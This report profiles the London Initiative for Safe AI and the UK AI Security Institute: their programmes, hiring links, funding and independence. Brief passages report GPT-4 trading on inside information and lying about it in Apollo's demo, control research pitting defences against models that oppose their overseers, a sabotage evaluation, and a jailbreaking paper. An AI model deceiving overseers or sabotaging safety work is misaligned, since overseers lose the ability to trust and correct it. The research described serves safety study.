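# The London Initiative for Safe AI and the UK AI Security Institute

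## What LISA and the AI Security Institute are

The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) is a charity that runs a shared office near Old Street in London. Its members work on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. The AI Security Institute (AISI, or the institute) is part of the UK government, and its staff test the most capable AI systems and research their risks. Both date from 2023. There is no known formal tie between them.

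In the post that introduced LISA, Fox, Brozowski and colleagues argued that London needed both organisations because the AI Security Institute concentrates on evaluating the newest models, while LISA would be a place for fundamental research. They called the relationship "complementary and collaborative", partly because LISA housed Apollo Research, a small organisation that was also a partner of the institute. This description comes from LISA's founders, and sharing a partner does not mean that LISA and the institute had an agreement with each other.

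### The charity and its office

LISA opened in September 2023. Fox and colleagues list its team as James Fox, Mike Brozowski, Joe Murray, Nina Wolff-Ingham, Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith. Kidd also co-directs MATS, a research fellowship in Berkeley and London that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. The first advisory board consisted of Henry Sleight, Jessica Rumbelow, Marius Hobbhahn, Jamie Bernardi and Callum McDougall. They came from the organisations that used the office, such as Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs. The board also advised on admissions, so the first tenants had a say in who joined them.

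LISA's founders argued that the office was needed because people who finish a training programme or a relevant PhD often cannot find a job in AI safety, where few organisations are hiring. They then work alone, with nobody nearby to question their ideas, and do legal and administrative chores that an employer would otherwise handle. LISA offers them a desk at any hour, lunch and dinner, meeting rooms, and help with visas and housing. Long-term residents pay rates that vary with their circumstances, and a limited number of short-term visitors pay nothing. LISA also relies on grants, including £563,600 that Open Philanthropy recommended for general support.

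LISA admits affiliates, visitors, residents and whole organisations as members, and it has always been selective. Fox and colleagues wanted applicants whose aims matched LISA's, who were already competent researchers and who would fit in with the others. They expected most residents to have a record of good AI safety research or a convincing reference. People chosen this way might have found good jobs without LISA, which makes it harder to tell what the office did for them.

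LISA also holds events for people new to AI safety. In 2026 it held an evening event, *How can I make AI go well?*, for professionals thinking of moving into the field, and it joined BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, in a hackathon for beginners. BlueDot Impact's *Hackathon* required no coding skills and listed LISA's office at 25 Holywell Row as its venue.

LISA's legal entity is Safe AI London Ltd, a company that dates from 19 June 2023. Endole's company data page, *Safe Ai London Ltd*, lists its earlier address as a Techspace building on Commercial Road in east London, and reports five employees and net assets of about £303,000 in June 2024. Fox, Brozowski and Smith left the board on 25 July 2024, the same day the company adopted new articles of association, but Fox and Brozowski continued to run the office. The departures were probably a step towards charitable status, because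 charity trustees in England are normally unpaid.

The Charity Commission registered the charity on 14 January 2025. The charity's register entry, *SAFE AI LONDON LTD*, gives two purposes: advancing education in AI safety, including research, and protecting the public by contributing to the safe development, use, governance and regulation of AI. In 2026 the Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* listed six trustees: Charles Ciumei KC (chair), Kidd, Adam Gleave, David Norman, Andrew Sutton and Connor Campbell, who joined on 19 March 2026.

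It is less clear who runs LISA day to day. In early 2025 LISA advertised for a chief executive to lead its five full-time staff, at a salary of £95,000 to £125,000. According to a comment under the advert, LISA had never had a chief executive, and Brozowski, as operations director, and Fox, as research director, led it together. The public record does not show whether anyone took the job.

### Who works there

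At the time of that advert, the resident organisations included Apollo Research and BlueDot Impact, and individual researchers came from more than 50 other organisations and universities. A more recent list, in LASR Labs' call for applications for early 2027, includes Apollo Research, IAPS (an AI policy think tank), Tarbell (which supports journalism about AI), ARENA and Pivotal. The list gives only examples, so BlueDot may still be a resident.

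Apollo Research is the LISA member that also works with the institute. It studies scheming, in which an AI system pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people overseeing it. In autumn 2025 Apollo's job advert *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* placed its office in a building shared with LISA. *Senior Security Engineer*, an Apollo advert still circulating in 2026, repeats the wording, so Apollo still appears to be at LISA's address. Apollo has meanwhile become a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose. It is harder to tell whether Apollo remains a member in the original sense or is now a neighbour with its own premises, because either could share the building.

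The hosted programmes are courses and fellowships that other bodies run in LISA's office:

- **ARENA**, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a machine learning course of four to five weeks. Fox describes its aim as giving people the engineering skills to contribute directly to technical AI safety.
- **LASR Labs** (London AI Safety Research Labs) lasts 13 weeks. Participants spend the first week assessing possible projects, then form teams of three or four and write a paper under an experienced supervisor. The next round runs from 11 January to 9 April 2027 and pays each participant £15,000 towards living costs.
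- **The MATS extension** funds MATS fellows for a further 6 to 12 months of research.
- **Pivotal** runs a research fellowship with mentors.
- **The PIBBSS Fellowship** brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety.
- **Catalyze Impact** helps founders start new AI safety organisations. Eleven took part in the pilot round described in Catalyze's *Introducing 11 new AI safety organizations*, which ran in London in the winter of 2024/25.

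LISA's advert of early 2025 lists all six. The LASR Labs call confirms only ARENA, Pivotal and LASR Labs for 2026, so the other three may no longer use the office.

LASR Labs is unrelated to the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a partnership of government, universities and industry that began in 2024 and works on national security. Safe AI London is a community group separate from LISA, even though LISA's legal name is Safe AI London Ltd.

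### The institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a 2023 government team named after "frontier" models, the most capable of their day. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. In a New York Times report, reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalls that the pace of progress surprised even them. In November 2023 he announced the new institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, at an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

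The AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But Kyle also said that its work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, said that it had concentrated on security from the start.

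Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that the government had earlier promised to address a wider range of harms through the institute and was now removing bias from its scope (Say, *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*). By the end of the year, Beaumont (2025), one of the institute's leaders, also described a shift to "a clearer, more focused remit" in *Our 2025 year in review*.

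The narrowing did not affect the subjects that LISA's programmes mostly teach. The AI Security Institute's website still lists alignment, the study of whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, and control, the study of how to oversee systems that may not do so. LASR Labs says its projects usually cover alignment, control and evaluation, which is structured testing of what an AI system can do or tends to do.

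In July 2026, the government abolished the institute's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and divided its functions among other departments. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, along with AI strategy and the adoption of AI in public services. The stated reason for the move was to speed up that adoption, and the document does not mention testing models. The changes also create an AI Taskforce, separate from the 2023 taskforce, to pursue growth and public sector reform. The UK government's *AI Security Institute*, the official description of the institute, still gives its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

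In August 2026, UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* reported that the institute's new director was Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser on AI who had helped set it up. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was returning to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Nate Burnikell, a civil servant most recently at the abolished department, became chief strategy officer.

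### What the institute does, and with what

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to Beaumont. It also funds outside research and publishes software for other testers, mainly Inspect, an open-source tool for building and running evaluations. Its test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 illustrates its main work. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April but kept it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The Star reports that the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and that it published its findings within six days.

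Its testers used two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts. The other kind simulates a whole attack. One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance of a company's network to full control of it, and the testers estimate it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

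The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the limits of these results. The simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The testers therefore concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it had access to the network, but left open whether it could get through good defences. The model also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the test revealed little about its skill with the equipment. Within weeks, a newer version had solved "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

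The institute has no regulatory power, so it cannot order changes to a model or block its release. It can tell a company that a model is dangerous, and companies do try to fix the faults it finds. The New York Times reported that the institute's researchers receive no information about how the top models are made, but the institute claims on its website to have "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both could be true if companies discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details.

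The newspaper reports that the institute has £360 million of government money and roughly 100 employees. The £360 million must be a total over several years, because the AI Security Institute puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, on a page that predates its move to the Cabinet Office. At that rate, £360 million would last about five and a half years. The newspaper compares the institute with its American counterpart, which was to receive about $10 million in 2026. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £360 million is nearly fifty times that amount, but the institute's annual funding is only about nine times as much.

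By its own count, the institute has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams, so the newspaper's figure of 100 seems to cover only the technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, which announces the hiring of one of the institute's strategists, describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in two years. The exact total is not public, but by any of these figures the institute is many times the size of LISA's team of five.

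### Who counts as LISA-linked

The number of people who have gone from LISA to the institute depends on who counts as having been at LISA. In this report, a person is "LISA-linked" if they have worked from LISA's office as a resident, on the staff of a member organisation or in a hosted programme. Attending an event there is not enough. The term does not indicate whether the office changed someone's career.

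A LASR Labs participant is LISA-linked because the programme is full-time and takes place in LISA's office. A MATS fellow who worked only in Berkeley is not, even though other MATS fellows have had desks at LISA. Coming to an evening talk does not make a civil servant LISA-linked either.

In LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, Will Saunter of BlueDot Impact describes working with a civil servant who was often at the office and found it useful to have AI safety researchers there to talk to. Saunter does not specify whether this person was a resident, which would make them LISA-linked, or BlueDot's guest, which would not. A cautious count would therefore leave them out.

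## How researchers move between LISA's programmes and the institute

A researcher who goes from LISA to the AI Security Institute typically wins a place on a programme hosted at LISA, trains or writes a paper there, meets some of the institute's staff, then applies for and gets an advertised job. Public evidence supports each step, but Giorgi Giglemiani is the only publicly named person who clearly went from a LISA programme to the institute. There are certainly others, but nobody has published how many.

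### Getting onto a programme

ARENA publishes the most detail about how it chooses people. Applications for its summer 2026 round, ARENA 8.0, opened on 24 February, followed by a coding test in March and early April and then a week of interviews. ARENA notified successful applicants on 15 April, about six weeks before the course began. It looks for technical ability, especially in Python, and for people likely to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. It advertises in specialist channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board, so most applicants already know something about the field. Of the 26 people who finished ARENA 8.0, twelve had a doctorate or were studying for one, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships.

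LASR Labs selects participants through a skills assessment and an interview, and wants people who hope to join a technical safety team within a year. Its past participants range from undergraduates to engineers with a decade at Google. The MATS extension is harder to enter because MATS picks its fellows from the strongest people in its 12-week main programme, which is itself selective.

This selection, like LISA's own admissions, makes the later career figures hard to interpret, because the institute might have hired many of these people anyway.

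### Training and meeting the institute's staff

ARENA spends one of its five weeks on evaluations, the institute's main work, and teaches them partly with the institute's software, Inspect. Participants in ARENA 8.0 rated their confidence in evaluations at an average of 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. They estimated that learning the evaluations material on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, the shortest time for any part of the course, compared with 3.3 weeks for reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results).

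A LASR participant leaves with a paper, which is closer to what the institute asks for than ARENA's week-long final project. The institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert for its Model Transparency team (deadline 7 June 2026) requires a record of good work, such as publications or blog posts. For research scientists, it lists training in technical AI safety, "such as through the MATS program or similar", as useful but not essential. The institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert (deadline 30 September 2026) favours applicants with papers at leading machine learning conferences. LASR teams had three papers in the main programme of one such conference, NeurIPS, in 2025.

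Participants also meet people who work at the institute. At ARENA 6.0 in autumn 2025, Joseph Bloom and Shannon Yang gave careers talks, and Cozmin Ududec spoke during the week on evaluations. Yang gave another careers talk at ARENA 7.0 in early 2026. Jordan Taylor gave a guest talk at ARENA 8.0 during the week on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The institute does not give careers talks at every round, and those at ARENA 8.0 came from MATS and Apollo Research.

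Supervisors spend much more time with programme participants than speakers do. LASR Labs names three recent supervisors from the institute: David Africa of the alignment team, Magda Dubois of the science of evaluations team, and Satvik Golechha of the Model Transparency team. Robert Kirk also supervised in LASR Labs' winter 2026 round. MATS describes him as acting lead of the institute's alignment red-teaming group, which tests whether models can be pushed into behaving badly. Pivotal's fellowship, which lasted nine weeks in early 2026, also offers mentors from the institute. Asa Cooper Stickland, a researcher at the institute, has mentored for Pivotal, according to MATS's *Asa Cooper Stickland*.

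A supervisor who spends twelve weeks on a paper with someone learns more about them than an interviewer can. Some supervisors are also close to the institute's recruitment. Bloom leads the Model Transparency team, which was hiring in June 2026, and Golechha works on it. These contacts have probably helped someone, if only to find out which jobs were coming up, but there is no direct evidence that they have led to a hire. LASR Labs reports that many alumni have continued working with their supervisors, but does not say whether any of those supervisors were at the institute.

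### Applying to the institute

People who know someone at the institute still have to apply. The June advert lists six possible stages: an application review, a screening call, a technical assessment, a research interview, a behavioural interview and a final interview with senior leaders.

According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, the institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts, including research posts, and sponsors their visas. Applicants for non-technical posts must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by having Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. The careers page predates the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, but the September advert also invites applicants of any nationality.

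Security vetting is more likely to cause trouble for someone who came to London for a course. Both adverts list a criminal record check and the government's basic pre-employment check as requirements, and eligibility for a counter-terrorist check as a strong preference. The counter-terrorist check usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Five weeks at ARENA or 13 weeks at LASR Labs would cover little of that, and a full year on the MATS extension would cover only half. Developed vetting, the highest level that the institute mentions, usually requires ten years or more. A newcomer could still get the job, since eligibility for the counter-terrorist check is only a preference, but participants who already live in the UK have an advantage. The programmes recruit internationally. ARENA 8.0 drew people from as far away as India and Argentina, and about half of MATS fellows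 are international.

Most offers for technical posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. The institute expected to fill the Model Transparency posts at £85,000 to £95,000, or possibly £105,000 to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate. Its 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary, which is about half of the total at that level. The rest is a "technical allowance", which lets the institute pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. Senior leaders can earn more than £145,000, and the institute said in an earlier advert, *Research Director*, that it would consider a higher salary for that post.

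These salaries are probably attractive to someone leaving a LISA programme. LASR Labs pays £15,000 for 13 weeks, equivalent to £60,000 a year, which is slightly less than the institute's lowest band. AI companies pay much more, and The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars to join. The institute therefore probably has more difficulty competing on pay for experienced researchers than for the early-career people whom LISA's programmes mostly train.

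### What the programmes report about hires

The earliest claim comes from the launch post by LISA's founders, in which Fox and colleagues reported that the institute had hired LISA residents, as had Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. They did not say how many residents the institute had hired, who those residents were or what they had done before joining LISA.

LASR Labs reports that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, and lists the institute among their employers. It does not say how many alumni it has or how many of them went to the institute. It gave the same percentage in its calls for the summer 2026 and early 2027 rounds. Its call for spring 2025 gave no percentage but already listed the institute, so at least one alumnus had gone to work there by late 2024.

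MATS has had 446 fellows in four years, and about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. MATS's *Program Manager* (2026), a job advert, lists the institute among the places where extension fellows find work, but again gives no number. These figures are also limited as evidence about LISA. Recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, who work in Berkeley, in London or remotely, and MATS now has its own London office, so a fellow who went from the extension to the institute may never have had a desk at LISA.

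Pivotal, which was in its seventh cohort in early 2026, also lists the institute among its alumni's employers and gives no count.

The LASR and MATS percentages are high, but both organisations are so selective that the percentages are weak evidence of the programmes' effect. Comparing participants with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place would be more useful, but neither organisation includes such a comparison with its percentages.

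### What ARENA's numbers show

ARENA's reports are more useful because they separate people who already had a job from people who found an opening through the course. ARENA 8.0 received 571 applications. ARENA gives the number selected as 30 in one place and 35 in another. The figure of 35 fits better with the attendance numbers, since eight of those selected could not attend and 27 started. One left partway through, and 26 finished.

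On the last day of the ARENA course, six of the 26 participants (23%) had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, due to start within four months. According to a footnote, all six had their offers before the course began, so ARENA did not get them hired, though it may have prepared them for the jobs.

Another six were in a hiring process, and two of them told ARENA that this was a direct result of being at ARENA or LISA. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", meaning placements that would not have happened without the course, but both could still have been rejected. The claim also rests on the participants' own judgement and does not separate the effect of the course from that of the office.

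The six jobs are good evidence that ARENA attracts people whom AI safety employers already want. The two hiring processes matter more here because they suggest, though less strongly, that five weeks in LISA's office can lead to an opening that someone would otherwise have missed.

The two previous rounds look similar:

| Round | Applications | Finishers | Confirmed full-time jobs | Hiring processes begun through ARENA or LISA |
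|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 6.0 (September–October 2025) | about 280 | 27 | 4 | at least 2 |
| ARENA 7.0 (January–February 2026) | about 370 | 29 | none reported | 1 |
| ARENA 8.0 (May–June 2026) | 571 | 26 | 6 | 2 |

At least some of the four jobs after ARENA 6.0 continued work the participants were already doing. One other participant in that round found a part-time role in AI safety through the course. Across the three rounds, the 82 people who finished credited ARENA or LISA with at least five hiring processes and one part-time job. Applications doubled over that period, while the number of openings participants traced to the course stayed about the same.

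These numbers probably understate ARENA's effect, because the survey takes place on the final day. Eight more participants in ARENA 8.0 were applying for jobs in AI safety by then, and five planned to. Some may have found work since, helped by skills or contacts from the course. A survey a year later would count them, and could also include the eight people who were selected but could not come, as a small and imperfect comparison group.

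None of the three reports names the employers behind these jobs and hiring processes, so several could be at the institute, or none. The reports do give affiliations for two participants who also spoke as guests, and neither was at the institute. Liza Tennant, who took part in ARENA 5.0, now works at Google DeepMind, and Alex Modell, who took part in ARENA 6.0, was at Imperial College.

### People whose moves are public

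MATS lists Giglemiani as a research engineer at the institute who previously did research at LASR Labs, which links Giglemiani to LISA. The LASR project was on sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. At the institute, Giglemiani co-wrote *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a paper on an automated way to get past a model's safeguards. The Misuse Red Team lists the paper among its work. MATS also places Giglemiani in the institute's red-team stream, through which institute staff mentor MATS fellows, so a former LISA trainee seems to be helping to train new researchers. The profile doesn't include dates or details of how Giglemiani got the job, so it is evidence of the move but not that LASR Labs or LISA caused it.

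Bloom's link to LISA is less certain, even though he has more connections to the programmes. MATS's *Joseph Bloom* describes him as a fellow in the fifth MATS cohort, under Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and as a former LASR mentor. His own short biography, also titled *Joseph Bloom*, adds that he co-founded Decode Research, which builds infrastructure for AI safety research, and worked independently before joining the institute. Neither account mentions LISA. He may well have spent time in the office as a LASR mentor, but mentors can work from elsewhere, and his MATS fellowship does not show where he was based, so he should not count as LISA-linked without better evidence.

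The same caution applies to two of his colleagues. Golechha was a MATS fellow in summer 2024, according to MATS's *Satvik Golechha*. Cooper Stickland did MATS with Owain Evans and was a postdoctoral researcher at New York University. Both now work at the institute and have supervised or mentored for programmes at LISA, but there is no record that either worked at LISA before the institute hired him. Counting every MATS alumnus would raise the total from one to four, and three of the four might have no earlier connection with LISA.

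Other researchers join the institute without going through any of these programmes, as far as their profiles show. Kirk, for example, completed a PhD at University College London in January 2025. Some people also work with the institute's staff while employed by another organisation. Bostock's personal website, *Jonathan Bostock*, describes his work alongside the institute's staff on the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs.

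### Moves out of the institute

The best-documented departure is that of Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist. He agreed in December 2023 to leave Google DeepMind for the institute, and started as a research director in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving announced that he was returning to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment research nonprofit there. He called the institute his favourite job to date and planned to stay on as an adviser.

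Irving also wrote that when he left DeepMind, he thought most of the technical safety work he cared about fitted better inside AI companies, which have the largest models and the fullest access to them. He now thinks he was wrong, because companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies and independent organisations might find others that work. He is setting up his own organisation, more than 5,000 miles from LISA's office. LISA's founders made a similar argument for supporting small organisations.

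The institute also lists Yarin Gal as a former research director, without saying where he went. More departures are likely, because some people at the institute regard their jobs as a government "tour of duty", and the institute asked for a commitment of only 12 months when it advertised the research director job.

There is no public record of anyone leaving the institute to work at LISA. LISA has only a few jobs, so a former institute researcher would be more likely to join one of its member organisations, such as Apollo Research, but no named example of that is known either. Institute staff who take part in LISA's programmes do so as speakers, supervisors and mentors, and keep their government jobs.

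## Shared partners, tools and funders, and the question of independence

The institute has paid at least two organisations with a presence at LISA for work on evaluations: Apollo Research, and Arcadia Impact, which runs LASR Labs there. There is no public record of it paying LISA itself.

### Apollo Research

LISA's founders were right to call Apollo a partner of the institute. On 30 October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced partnerships with Apollo and with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for sharing access to data and models. That brought its partners to 11. The Taskforce was already working with Apollo on the risk that people could lose control of AI systems.

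Two days later, Apollo Research showed visitors to the Bletchley Park summit a simulation in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, traded illegally on inside information. According to Apollo's *Our research on strategic deception presented at the UK’s AI Safety Summit* (2023), the model did this consistently when put under pressure, then lied about it and stuck to the lie when asked directly.

Apollo Research's partnership with the institute included paid work. In a May 2024 review of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) reported that the institute had contracted it to build evaluations of deception, but did not give the price. Apollo had two commercial contracts and seven philanthropic funding sources by then, so the government was only one of several sources of income. The contract may have ended since.

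Apollo also relies on the institute's evaluation software, Inspect. When AISI released a guide for other testers, it reported that Apollo had dropped its own software after trying Inspect for three months and now builds all its new evaluations with Inspect. Apollo particularly wanted the secure "sandboxes", closed environments in which an AI system can act without affecting anything outside them.

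Sharing LISA's office probably did not lead to the partnership. LISA had been open for less than two months when the Taskforce announced the partnership, and most of the other partners, such as RAND and Redwood Research, are American.

### BlueDot Impact and contact with government

BlueDot Impact's link is with the UK government in general. In LISA's collection of testimonials, Will Saunter says being in the office helped BlueDot find extra facilitators at the last minute for its in-person workshops with the government. He also mentions a civil servant who often used the office. He does not say which department the workshops were for or where the civil servant worked, so neither is evidence of a tie with the institute. The testimonials seem to date from late 2023, and BlueDot may have stopped running the workshops.

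On the same page, Jessica Rumbelow of Leap Labs, a small research company then based at LISA, says more broadly that LISA's connections made it "far easier" to work with government and other labs, because members could often refer each other to the right person. This is the best evidence that the office itself helped members make contacts in government, but Rumbelow sat on LISA's advisory board and gives no example.

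### Inspect and Arcadia Impact

The institute released Inspect in May 2024. Anyone can use it, and more than 240 people have contributed to it. ARENA's decision to teach it is therefore weak evidence of a relationship with the institute, especially as a course on evaluations would probably cover Inspect anyway.

Arcadia Impact has a closer tie to the institute. In November 2024, the institute released Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. According to Allaire in *Announcing Inspect Evals*, the institute built it with Arcadia and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Until then, each organisation tended to write its own version of the same published tests, which wasted effort and meant nobody checked the others' work. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) confirms the three founding partners and counts more than 70 evaluations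 in the collection eight months after its release.

The institute has paid Arcadia to manage the collection since January 2025. *Inspect Evals*, a funding request that Arcadia posted that autumn on the charitable grants site Manifund, puts the value of the work so far at about £110,000, less than 0.2% of the institute's annual funding. Arcadia had asked the institute to pay for the equivalent of three full-time staff, up from 1.5. It got enough for 1.2, because of a tight budget and a new requirement to include VAT, and asked donors for another $50,000.

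Two of the donors have connections to LISA's programmes. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, gave $10,000 from a budget that Manifund lets him distribute, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a MATS mentor, gave $20,000. Hobbhahn's company uses Inspect, so he had a practical reason to support it. Both thought a larger funder should take over.

Arcadia also hired Jay Bailey, a founding member of the institute's staff and a former MATS fellow, as the project's technical lead. He is the clearest known example of someone moving from the institute to an organisation that runs a programme at LISA. There is no sign that he works from LISA's office, though, and several of his colleagues on the project were in Melbourne or Sydney. The contract therefore connects the institute to Arcadia much more than to LISA, and it did not pay for LASR Labs. Generality Labs, another London nonprofit, now maintains the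 collection, according to its *inspect-evals 0.30.0*.

### Other money from the institute

The institute's larger contracts show no link to LISA. In October 2024, it hired Smarter Society for £2.3 million to run a fund for outside evaluations. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025) does not list who received money to build the evaluations, so a LISA member could be among the recipients. The institute also awarded £5 million to Rethink Priorities UK, a research organisation with an address in Eastbourne, for work on cyber and autonomous capabilities. Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records 18 bids for that contract, which suggests the institute has plenty of suppliers to choose from.

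The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* that the first grants went to researchers in eight countries. Some projects could involve people at LISA. Part of the money comes from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so companies whose models the institute tests help pay for research it commissions.

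### Does the institute make LISA redundant?

Fox and colleagues denied that the institute made LISA redundant, arguing that the institute evaluates frontier models while LISA houses fundamental research. Both descriptions are only partly accurate.

Fundamental research was already one of the institute's three priorities in early 2024, alongside evaluations and the exchange of information, according to *Second Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024). Geoffrey Irving, who joined that spring, describes in *Reflections on AISI* how the research grew. He helped start a team on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and the team later split into several.

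One subject the institute's researchers studied was control, meaning defences against a model that might work against its overseers. No AI company had such defences in place, so the researchers simulated them, with one team building defences and another trying to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring of this kind. Irving moved on to alignment, where he favours pursuing many approaches at once because no single one is likely to succeed.

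Some of this work is also evaluation. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two Anthropic models often refused to help. The researchers had to develop new methods for the test, so the evaluation is hard to separate from the alignment research.

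LISA houses fundamental research. In its first year, Apollo's interpretability team published new methods, including one that mostly did not work. But Apollo describes itself as an evaluation organisation, ARENA spends a week on evaluations, and BlueDot teaches courses. Apollo's work resembles the institute's more than any other LISA member's does, although Fox and colleagues offered Apollo as proof that LISA and the institute complement each other.

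LISA and the institute still do different jobs. The institute employs researchers and sets their priorities. It says it can test models before release and has priority access to government computing power worth more than £1.5 billion. It also has the attention of ministers and officials. In Irving's first days there, the institute was asked to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. LISA's tenants choose their own subjects and mostly find their own money. Someone whose idea does not interest the institute, or who could not pass its security checks, can still pursue that idea at LISA.

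Irving writes that the institute's work is sometimes valuable because it happens inside government, and sometimes because the institute is "an independent research org full of talented people". An outside organisation could also do the second kind of work, which is where the institute and LISA's tenants overlap most. If Irving is right that the field needs many independent organisations, this overlap does not make either redundant.

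The institute also has to stay on good terms with AI companies because it has no legal right to see their models. Irving told TIME that such a relationship is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime" (*Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety*, 2025). A researcher at LISA who studies publicly available models does not have this problem, but Apollo, which has worked for OpenAI, may.

LISA's founders were probably right that the institute did not make LISA redundant, but the division of subjects between the two was a weak reason for thinking so. MATS's London office, which now has its own managers and operations staff, is a closer substitute for LISA than the institute is.

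### Does a small network narrow the government's view?

The other worry is that the same small group of people trains, funds and hires AI safety researchers, and that the government therefore hears only one view of AI. Critics raised a version of this worry in 2023 when writing about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and whose donors have given heavily to AI safety.

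The most detailed criticism came from The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, in Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023). It reported that David Krueger, a Taskforce researcher, had helped obtain an Open Philanthropy grant for Mila, the Montreal research centre founded by Yoshua Bengio, another Taskforce member. Paul Christiano, also a member, had advised Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, where he worked. The Citizens also objected to ties with companies. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment firm whose backers included two founders of DeepMind. These connections justify asking questions, but the article does not identify any decision they changed.

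spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), an opinion piece, was blunter: "The weirdos have captured Westminster." It blamed money from billionaires such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. More recently, AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, wrote that effective altruism receives "outsized resources", though it was not writing about Britain in particular.

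LISA belongs to the network these critics had in mind. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, which supports LISA (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025) and has also funded ARENA. The boards overlap too. MATS lists Ryan Kidd as its chief executive, a LISA board member, and an adviser to Pivotal and Catalyze Impact. Connor Campbell chairs BlueDot's board and sits on those of LISA and MATS. Another MATS board member runs the AI programme at the funder Longview Philanthropy and co-founded IAPS, which works from LISA.

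The institute is less entangled, since its money comes mainly from taxpayers and none of the leaders named on its website is a LISA trustee. But a manager of the MATS extension in London used to run the Alignment Project's grant process at the institute, and institute staff teach and supervise at LISA. Apollo Research published *Recommendations For The Next Stages Of The Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) 19 days before the Taskforce named Apollo as a partner. The Taskforce was probably already working with Apollo when the paper came out, so the timing does not show that the advice won Apollo the partnership, but it does show how easily an organisation in a small field can be both an adviser and a supplier.

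It is less clear that everyone in this network thinks alike. Fox and colleagues promised to support a wide range of research agendas, so that the agendas would not all fail together, and to guard against groupthink. But LISA's members are chosen partly for shared aims, so they could disagree about how to make advanced AI safe and still agree that this matters more than, say, biased hiring software. LISA's policy addresses narrowness in how members approach AI safety, but not in which AI problems they think matter most. Groupthink is a realistic concern, since Irving sees some of it in the safety teams of AI companies.

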